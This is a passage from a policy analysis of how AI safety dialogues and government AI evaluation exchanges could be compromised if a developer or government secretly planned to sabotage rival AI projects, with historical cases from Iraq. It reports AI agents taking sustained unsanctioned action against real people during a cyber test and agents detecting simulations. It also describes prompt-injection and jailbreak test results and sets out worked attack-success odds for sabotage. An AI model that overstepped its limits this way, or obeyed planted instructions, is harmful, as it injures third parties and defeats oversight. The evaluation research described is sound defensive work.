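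| What the dialogue covers | *B* | *L* | Highest chance of cover at which the institute stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Everything except security practice | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Everything except red lines | 0.6 | 3.8 | about 14% |

With these numbers, an institute that learned a participant had known of the plan would put the chance of cover at about 39 per cent. It would still narrowly choose to stay if it had never discussed security practice. If it had instead avoided discussing red lines because they sounded political, it would have lost much of the benefit and kept nearly all the risk.

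## Participants' ties to AI developers

An institute that reviews what its people said at a dialogue also has to work out who heard them. An AI company can learn from a dialogue without running or funding it, because one employee who attends can report what others said. If that company were later found to have a plan for unilateral AI intervention, the employee's presence would bring the dialogue under suspicion, and the presence of an adviser, a shareholder or a professor with a company grant might do the same.

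Many participants in the existing dialogues have ties to American or Chinese developers, and most of these ties are public. These ties are not evidence of a secret plan, and nobody has shown that any company or funder named here had one. But if such a plan were exposed, people would look at these ties first.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times first reported the meetings in January 2024. According to a summary in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions, and the two sides discussed AI risks and how to encourage investment in safety research. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to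 the Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that their main aim was to underline the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" that come with the wide use of AI models. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (The Virginia Star, 2024) repeats the remark. He seems to have meant dangers that every country shares. If a secret plan for AI intervention were exposed, a hostile reader could quote the word "vulnerabilities" alone and claim that the companies had gone to Geneva to look for vulnerabilities.

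The public did not know about the meetings, but a participant who declined to be named said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand. If so, Chinese officials could hardly complain later that American companies had attended secretly, though critics in China might ask why they had let Tsinghua's experts attend. The public account of the meetings relies on one newspaper's reporting, and the claim about the briefings comes from that participant alone.

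Staff from three AI developers made up one side of the Geneva meetings, so a secret plan at any of these companies would have directly discredited the meetings. But a plan to disable every rival would also have threatened the other two companies, whose staff could have truthfully told the Chinese participants that their companies had been targets too.

### Kinds of tie

Current employment is the strongest tie, because reporting to the company is part of an employee's job. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Sam Bowman of Anthropic, also a professor at New York University, as a signatory in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. No other current employee of an American frontier developer appears on the lists from the first four meetings. Chinese companies had more signatories. The chief executives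 of Zhipu AI and RealAI signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and a co-founder of Stepfun signed in Shanghai.

Former employees no longer send reports, and they would not have learned at work about a plan the company made after they left. But they may have friends there. They may also still own shares, which give them an interest in the company's success, however it comes about, but no access to its secrets. In early 2026 Anthropic opened a sale in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of their shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

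An adviser's knowledge is harder to judge, because one adviser may read a safety report once a year while another helps to set strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, is listed there as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. In the same year he proposed MAIM, a strategy of deterrence by sabotage, with Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive. The strategy was public and concerned states, so it is not evidence of a secret plan at either company, but if one were exposed, a critic could make these facts look like a conspiracy.

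Research funding can influence what someone studies and usually requires the recipient to report results. AI safety organisations differ on whether to accept it from AI developers. Transformer reports that METR, which tests advanced models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large developers. The IDAIS lists give job titles but not grants or shareholdings.

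Some outsiders also have privileged access to a company's models or records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research and two METR researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Government safety institutes get access through testing agreements with developers. People with such access need the company's permission to get it again.

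The loosest tie is through a donor who funds a dialogue and also has links with a developer. Participants in the dialogue may never have met anyone from the company.

### The money behind IDAIS

The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, but its largest known donor has old and close links with two of them. That donor, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended two grants to the Forum totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy's grants make up about 72 per cent of the two funders' total.

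The same donor supports several organisations linked to the Forum. FAR.AI was the Forum's fiscal sponsor until the Forum had its own charitable status. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, then joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records $6.65 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and related work. Open Philanthropy also recommended $828,049 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Guest and Williams's advice on what to discuss at Track II meetings.

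Open Philanthropy's links with developers go back at least to 2017, when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Under the agreement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee the company's safety work. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed on the grant page that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its main safety policy.

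The funder generally stopped publishing such relationships in August 2017, though Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* still requires staff to declare them internally. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a weaker source than the grant pages, says that in 2025 they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* says Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and will probably handle much of the wealth from the company's planned stock market listing. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Semafor that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

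A critic could therefore correctly say that an IDAIS meeting is linked to the Forum, the Forum to its donor, and the donor to a developer. But the grant pages and news reports do not describe Anthropic or OpenAI having any say in who attends IDAIS or what its participants discuss, and the OpenAI grant came six years before the first meeting.

The shared donor is also unsurprising, because the field has few large funders. Coefficient has said that it accounts for a large share of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other donors to contribute. It is the main funder of Transformer, which reported many of these links. If honest and dishonest organisers are equally likely to have this donor, an outsider can't use the link to judge their honesty.

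### Company and state in China

Chinese participants with ties to companies often have ties to the state as well. Three IDAIS signatories hold or have held senior posts at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes BAAI as a quasi-governmental body, funded by the central and Beijing governments, and as one of the leading developers of frontier models. Two signatories in Shanghai worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, and also held posts in an alliance of AI companies.

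Some of the best-known signatories have a formal role in representing China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a coalition that represents the country abroad and advises the government. Carnegie is a Washington think tank whose president also signed in Venice. The association gives a platform to Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Xue also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The association's leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear.

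Guest and colleagues think the Chinese government probably has more political influence over its universities and companies than the American government has over its own. They don't see this as a reason to exclude Chinese participants. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons, were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. But the difference would change how an exposure spread. If a Chinese company had a secret plan, many Americans would assume that Beijing had approved it. Washington could more plausibly deny knowing about an American company's plan. Even so, Chinese newspapers have already treated a think tank report as close to official policy on much weaker evidence.

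### How an outsider would infer guilt

Before concluding that a participant helped with a secret plan at her company, an outsider would have to ask whether she knew of the plan, whether she could pass information to the planners, and whether her employer benefited from the dialogue. A careless critic may treat a yes to one of these questions as a yes to all three.

Whether a company's delegate knew about the plan depends on whom the planners told. Suppose that 50 of the company's 5,000 employees knew, and that 20 of those 50 belonged to a group of 100 senior staff. If the delegate was also in that group, the chance that she knew was 20 per cent. The company-wide rate of 1 per cent would understate it, because companies don't choose delegates at random. A 20 per cent chance is a good reason to investigate her, but on these figures she probably knew nothing.

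A participant's information can reach the planners even if she didn't know about the plan. If her company circulates trip reports, one of the planners may read hers without ever speaking to her. Another participant may have known the whole plan and reported nothing. The outsider therefore needs to see who received the reports, regardless of what the participant had heard about the plan.

Whether developers benefit is the easiest question to answer yes, but that answer proves the least. According to Gardels, the Venice statement says that frontier developers must show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. The Oxford statement, posted on the website of Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, calls on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.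 Both demands would cost the signatories' employers money and limit their freedom. A critic would reply that only honest companies would comply, and that a company with a secret plan would expect to gain when its rivals slowed down.

The fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London in April 2026, produced a text that can be read as serving AI developers or as constraining them. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, reprints it in Chinese and English. The text calls on developers to restrict access to models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities, for instance by verifying users' identity. This would keep such models away from criminals but leave the capability with the developer. The text also calls for testing before release under a legal compact, which a company with something to hide would presumably dislike.

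The London statement is mainly about non-state actors, and its two versions define them differently. The English note includes non-governmental entities with the "intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities". A company planning to disable its rivals would fit if its plan counted as misuse, which the planners would deny. The Chinese note covers anyone acting without government authorisation, so the same company would fit whatever its motives, unless a government had approved the plan.

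| Kind of tie | Would the person know of a secret plan? | How information could reach the company | Interest shared with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employment | Possibly, if senior or close to the planners | Trip reports and conversations | Salary, promotion, shares |
| Former employment | Probably only if it predates the departure | Friends who still work there | Often shares |
| Advisory role | Depends on what the company asks about | Calls and meetings | Fees, sometimes shares |
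| Shareholding | No | None | Value of the shares |
| Research funding | Very unlikely | Progress reports and draft papers | Renewal of the grant |
| Privileged access to models | Unlikely, but may notice signs of one | Regular contact with staff | Continued access |
| Common donor | No | Only through the donor | Continued grants |

### Three invented participants

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to sabotage rivals' training runs, and a dialogue that includes three people connected to the developer meets four times before the plan becomes public.

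The company's policy lead attended every meeting and sent a two-page report to 30 colleagues after each one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that she knew of the plan and, if she did, a 25 per cent chance that she gathered information for it. The chance that she knowingly gathered information is then 5 per cent. Suppose also that, in the 80 per cent of cases where she knew nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that the planners used her reports. This adds 8 per cent, so the chance that the plan drew on the dialogue through her is 13 per cent. She knew nothing of the plan in 8 of those 13 cases, so an inquiry that cleared her would not rule out that the planners had used the dialogue. The rival institute would also need to know who had opened the reports.

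An academic at the same meetings used a company grant to pay two doctoral students who study how to detect tampered training data. The company had no reason to tell him about a sabotage plan. But he asked Chinese colleagues about their detection methods because that was his field, and he sent the company a draft paper that drew on their answers. An outsider might conclude that the company had commissioned him to find weaknesses. A grant for work on translation software would probably have attracted no attention. A responsible developer would also want to fund the detection research, though, and comparing his draft with published work could show whether he had passed on anything new. If he had not, his tie would do the dialogue little harm.

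The third participant, a retired defence official, advised the company by telephone for one day a month and was paid partly in shares. He wrote no reports. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes participants in one series of US–China talks as influential experts with close government ties, so his background would not be unusual. The company might have told him about the plan to learn how governments would react, or it might have asked him only about export rules.

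Rivals would probably suspect the former ministry official most, although there is less evidence against him than against the policy lead. Her reports look bad, but they show what she passed on, whereas nobody can check what he said on the telephone. Rivals would also ask whether his old ministry had known of the plan, and could then come to suspect the state as well as the company.

### With or without the companies

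An organiser could avoid some of this by inviting nobody from a developer, but the dialogue would then lack people who know how the newest systems behave. One source told the Financial Times that there could be no international standards on AI safety without agreement among the kind of people who met in Geneva. China-US Focus similarly argues that company experts can contribute on research, technical measures and governance. Governments can't easily supply this knowledge themselves because, according to Berger, the American and British safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

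Only the American side brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, which made no meaningful progress, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is a better argument for sending experts from both countries than for leaving them out.

The earlier calculation can show when including company staff is worth the risk. Suppose that with them the gain *B* is 1 and the loss *L* is 4, as before. Without them the discussion is more general, so *B* falls to 0.5 and *L* to 1. The table gives the expected value of attending in each case.

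| Chance of cover | Value with company staff | Value without them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | about 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 15% | 0.25 | about 0.28 |
| 26% | −0.30 | 0.11 |
| 39% | −0.95 | about −0.09 |

With these figures, an institute should want company staff included as long as it puts the chance of cover below about 14 per cent. An institute whose estimate rose from 5 to about 10 per cent on learning that a participant's employer held a plan would still want them included. A more suspicious institute, whose estimate rose from 15 to 26 per cent on the same news, would leave a dialogue that included company staff but stay in one that did not. Excluding them would probably also lower the chance of cover, so the case for exclusion is somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

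If a secret plan for unilateral AI intervention were exposed, an AI developer's employee whose attendance at a dialogue had been public from the start would look much less like a spy than one whose attendance a newspaper revealed. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations invites people from industry to its dialogue on the digital economy and publishes both delegation lists. Guest and colleagues, however, suggest that organisers consider keeping attendance confidential, or announcing only some of the names, because some people will speak more freely if they are not named, or will attend only on that condition.

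Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to ensure participants understand the limits of one another's influence. Trust then suffers less if a participant's organisation acts against the views she expressed. This would help a safety researcher who had argued for red lines while a closed team at her company planned to cross them, provided she had not known about the plan.

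## Exchanges among government safety institutes

The Network's ten members are all state bodies, so if one of their governments held a plan for unilateral AI intervention, a member institute would be working for the government behind it. An evaluator from that institute could tell foreign colleagues that she doesn't decide what her ministers do, just as a company researcher at a dialogue can say this about her employer. But the evaluator attends as her ministers' representative, and foreign institutes share work with hers because it belongs to the state.

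Most of the ten governments are allies or close partners that already trust one another on matters more sensitive than AI testing. Several institutes had signed bilateral agreements before the Network's first conference, in San Francisco in November 2024. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* noted at the time that China was "conspicuously absent".

### What the institutes share

Most of what the institutes share publicly is about evaluation methods. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the result is. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they did not settle how much evaluators should disclose, because a full account of a dangerous test can help someone reproduce the danger.

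In July 2026, government safety institutes met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. It tells outside evaluators how to choose tests, compare results and get a model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators disclose their aims and methods but withhold test material on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, along with what they know about defeating a model's safeguards.

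The public guidance would hardly help a planner at a frontier developer, who could ask colleagues instead, but the withheld material might. If two institutes exchanged that material privately and a secret plan were later exposed, outsiders would have no way to find out what the institutes had shared.

The Network also runs joint tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. Nine of the ten members took part, and the United States is not listed among them.

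For Singapore's strand, the institutes adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public test sets, and translated them from English into eight languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Mandarin. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A few left room for a careless mistake, such as posting a batch of tweets that included a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not hurt anyone. Two unnamed models served as agents and two others judged their behaviour, which people then assessed as well.

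The better agent behaved safely in an average of about 46 per cent of tasks, and the other in about 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation rather than action, the best results had reached about 99 per cent. The AI judges' verdicts differed from the human judges' on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation. With 156 tasks and a single run in each language, three tasks can move a pass rate by two points. Seah and colleagues put more weight on what they learned about testing than on the scores.

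This strand offered little for reconnaissance because it used public tasks, simulated tools and unnamed models. The cyber strand is more sensitive because it tested how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). People who design attack tests together learn how skilled their partners are at this work, and they may get to know the few specialists in each government who do it.

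### From safety to security

The British institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remains inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Network dropped "safety" from its own name in December (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025), and Britain became its coordinator at the same time. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the Network's new name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

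Britain's change was smaller than the new name suggests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's tests in "domains critical to national security and public safety" from November 2023, more than a year before the renaming. CAISI took on duties that are harder to describe as safety work. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to assess US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition and the use of adversaries' AI for "malign foreign influence". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists these tasks and also calls CAISI industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, so the office that studies Chinese developers is also a partner to American ones.

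### Tests of Chinese models

The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 shows that the two kinds of work can mix closely. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey instructions planted by an attacker. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Any hospital considering the model, in any country, would want to know this.

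But CAISI also compared the models' prices and counted how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest that America was winning against "adversary AI." Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) includes one reaction that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

CAISI has since tested several more. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and found that the gap was growing. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap stays roughly constant. But if CAISI only wanted to flatter American companies, it could have left out the results favourable to DeepSeek. The same evaluation found that the model nearly matched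 the best American ones in mathematics and was cheaper than a comparable American model in five of seven tests.

In July 2026, UK AISI joined CAISI in testing a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot AI released the model. The institutes tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of a target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, read the results as a challenge to growing anxiety in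 Washington about Chinese AI.

Britain has its own reasons for such tests, since criminals can download open-weight models (those whose weights the developer publishes). Its institute has also tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, by itself. But in the joint test, British evaluators worked directly with a US office whose declared task is to evaluate an adversary's AI. If Washington were later found to have planned to disable Chinese AI, Beijing could point to a published document with both institutes' names on it.

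China's recent official complaints concern a related dispute over AI distillation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless and said Washington was using security agencies to intervene in ordinary business, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but repeated that China was willing to hold government talks on AI. In Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications accused Washington of habitually confusing commercial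 competition with national security.

That objection would apply to CAISI's work too, and a Chinese journal has come close to making it. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank whose report on military strikes had annoyed Global Times, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. In an introduction to its translation, the journal Wenhua Zongheng wrote that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. American politicians also want more of this work. In a joint report with a classified annex, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned on 20 November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and it recommended working with allies.

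CAISI can test an open-weight Chinese model without its developer's help, so an exposed plan would not show that Chinese scientists had given away secrets through the evaluations. But it would change how people in China interpret the results. The hijacking results in particular would look less like a warning to users and more like a list of ways to attack the models.

### China's counterpart body

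The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the coalition that represents China abroad. The Carnegie Endowment calls it China's self-described counterpart to the institutes. It launched in Paris in February 2025 with an English-only website, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*.

IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes China's counterpart to CAISI as a network of several Chinese institutions, including universities, AI laboratories and think tanks. Unlike CAISI, it is not a government office with a staff of testers. It met foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025, though AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* doubted that it could turn its ambitions into influence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still has no body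 with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. Several ministries have a stake in the subject, as do the army and the Ministry of State Security.

An American evaluator looking for a Chinese partner would therefore probably meet people who already attend the unofficial dialogues. Xue Lan, who has signed IDAIS statements, introduced the association at an event in Paris. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a local partner of IDAIS, organised the event with Xue's institute at Tsinghua (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, 2025). If exposure of a secret plan embarrassed the association over a link with CAISI, the same people would have to defend IDAIS.

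The US–China incident channel may create such a link. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions.

### What an evaluator sees before release

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Under this kind of agreement, government evaluators look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then report what they find so that the developer can fix it. Access can include running a model with its safeguards switched off, as happened with the American closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison. Evaluators learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for cyber evaluations in the United States, but that process is also voluntary, according to Asia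 Society.

Evaluators see the model and whatever documents the company chooses to hand over, but not its strategy, and a plan to sabotage rivals need not leave any trace in the model. Great skill at breaking into networks is consistent with such a plan, but evaluators look for that skill anyway and would also find it in an honest company's model if it were there. If the plan came out, partner institutes would first want to know whether anyone at the evaluating institute had heard of it. Messages and meeting notes might show, for example, that a former colleague at the company had confided in an evaluator, or that an executive had sounded out the institute's director about how the government would react.

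Whether the tests had helped is harder to settle, because an honest test can help a planner. Before the Kimi K3 test, the two most reliable models had completed the simulated network attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Suppose a planner's model succeeds seven times in ten and the plan requires it to break into five rivals. If each attempt is independent, the chance that it gets into all five on the first try is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With three tries at each, the chance rises to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 per cent, for any one rival and about 87 per cent for all five, so the planner learns from the test that the plan depends on being able to try again.

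Real rivals would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no active defenders and did not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms. A real company that noticed the first attempt would make the second much harder. The developer could also run similar tests itself, so the institute's report would mostly give the planner an independent check. The report would be more incriminating if the developer had asked the institute to build a test network that resembled a particular rival's data centre.

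### If a developer held the plan

If a developer's plan were exposed, the allied institutes would probably stop testing that company's models for a while and ask CAISI, or whichever institute had tested them, for its correspondence with the company. They would have less reason to leave the Network. A plan to disable all rival projects would threaten developers in their own countries, and evaluators the company had deceived would be useful witnesses.

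Trust built elsewhere also helps. The table uses the same illustrative chances as before. The ally initially puts the chance that planners use the exchanges at 1 per cent. The Chinese counterpart, which is assumed to have some future link with the institute, initially puts it at 15 per cent.

| What the news shows | Ally starting at 1% | Chinese counterpart starting at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The institute had tested the developer's models | about 2% | about 26% |
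| An evaluator knew of the plan | about 11% | about 68% |
| The planners used the exchanges | about 86% | about 99% |

If the ally and the Chinese body both have a threshold of 20 per cent for leaving, the ally stays unless the planners used the exchanges, while the Chinese body leaves in every case. An ally may also have a higher threshold, because it depends on American evaluators for knowledge of models it can't test alone.

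The ally would still want answers about CAISI's closeness to industry. An institute whose access depends on a company's goodwill has a motive not to ask awkward questions, and the company may have relied on that. The British institute showed that an evaluator can admit a serious failure when it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

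CnAISDA would have a simpler complaint, that the American government had examined the planner's most powerful models with the safeguards off and nobody had warned China. CAISI might truthfully reply that it had found a dangerous ability but no plan. China could accept this and still refuse to exchange test methods, because it would also have no way to check whether CAISI knew about the next developer's plan. It might prefer to keep a narrow channel for reporting incidents, because a warning about a runaway agent would be useful even from a source it distrusted.

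### If a member government held the plan

Exposure of a member government's plan would do different damage from exposure of a company's, because the government's institute could not claim to be an outsider fooled by a company. Partners would ask what the institute's staff knew and which other governments had been told. If Washington had informed London but not Paris or Nairobi, French and Kenyan evaluators might trust the British institute less than an American scientist who had known nothing, and Britain could struggle to keep coordinating the Network.

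Allied governments' reactions would also depend on the plan's target. If it was aimed only at Chinese AI, some might privately approve and object mainly to not having been told. If it covered every foreign project, their own developers would have been targets too. In either case, the members could keep writing best-practice documents together, since a partner acting in bad faith gains little from a public guide. Joint cyber tests would be the most likely activity to stop.

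A government's own plan would be the worst case for the link with China. A Chinese official could treat a developer's plan as one company's crime and ask Washington to punish it. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers chip export controls, and its evaluators could not distance themselves from a plan made by their own government. NIST would also have less credibility in defending itself because of the earlier affair over the NSA's influence on one of its encryption standards. If the plan were Chinese, CnAISDA's university members might say they had not known about it, and some would be telling the truth. But the association says it represents China, so American officials would probably stop treating it as a group of independent scholars.

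### Whether open security duties leave less to expose

CAISI's defenders could argue that it has little to hide, because it openly assesses adversaries' AI and publishes the results under its own name. A Chinese body that agreed to work with CAISI would know this, so it would not be surprised by a leak showing that CAISI had briefed the Pentagon on DeepSeek's weaknesses. Like the expected report to Washington in the earlier example, the briefing would barely raise the Chinese body's suspicion.

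This is a good argument about briefings, where institutes with open security duties have an advantage over a scientific dialogue that claims no connection to national security. It does not extend to sabotage. An adversary can expect measurement from an institute with a public mandate to measure its AI, but evidence that evaluators had helped choose which Chinese data centre to disable would still be damning, regardless of the duties listed on CAISI's website.

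Security duties also make a plan easier to hide. Evaluators have good reasons to withhold attack methods and details of biological weapons, and the new American cyber evaluations are classified. After an exposure, even an institute with no part in the plan couldn't open all its files to an ally, so an institute that was involved could cite security as its reason for refusing. The British and American governments have long-standing arrangements for sharing secrets, which they could use to check whether each other's institutes were involved. CAISI and CnAISDA have no such arrangements, so China would have to judge CAISI's involvement from what CAISI was willing to publish.

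## Two cases of expert work used as cover: Iraq and Pakistan

This section uses two older cases to show how people react when expert work turns out to have been cover, because no AI case can. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi army, and in 2011 the CIA used a vaccination drive in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. Newspapers exposed both operations.

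### Hidden antennas in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. UNSCOM had to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, then check that Iraq did not rebuild them. National governments lent and paid most of its staff, as the United Nations (2000) acknowledged in its plan for the body that later replaced UNSCOM.

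Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. It denied having a biological weapons programme, but in 1995 UNSCOM reported evidence of a fairly extensive one, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraq also claimed that the United States and other hostile powers were using the inspections to spy. On 23 February 1999 a State Department spokesman said such charges could only serve Saddam Hussein's propaganda.

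A week later, on 2 March, the Washington Post published evidence that the charge was true. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and listening equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years without its knowledge. The services had used UNSCOM's camera system, which grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the cameras' tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

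The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays to pick up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Microwave links are narrow beams that are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites, so a relay station in the right place was very useful. Iraq had agreed to let inspectors see its factories sooner, and American intelligence used that agreement to listen to its army.

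UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate American eavesdropping operation called Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to follow Iraq's efforts to hide weapons from the inspectors. The hidden antennas, by contrast, mostly picked up ordinary military traffic, which was valuable to American military planners but useless to UNSCOM. An American official told Gellman that the intelligence agencies had wanted a second channel so they wouldn't have to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked.

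So they did not tell Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did tell Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return the newspaper's calls. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but they thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely.

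Several people noticed something odd. UNSCOM's director of operations clashed repeatedly with the relays' designer, an engineer who disclosed very little about his work. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio transmission whenever an American U-2 spy plane flew over, but couldn't identify the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that Americans were running a listening operation from the UN's headquarters there and reported this to Tehran in a message that British intelligence intercepted.

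In May 1997 the British asked the National Security Agency for an explanation and, according to Gellman's sources, did not get one. Britain and the United States had an unusually close intelligence relationship and the question was specific, but answering it would have revealed more than Washington wanted to share. This is discouraging for safety institutes that hope to rely on an ally's intelligence service after an exposure.

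Gellman's account rests on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi counterintelligence officers were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found any hidden antennas. But the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat the government's earlier categorical denials when Gellman asked them. Butler, who then ran UNSCOM, told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers".

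### The bombing and the exposure

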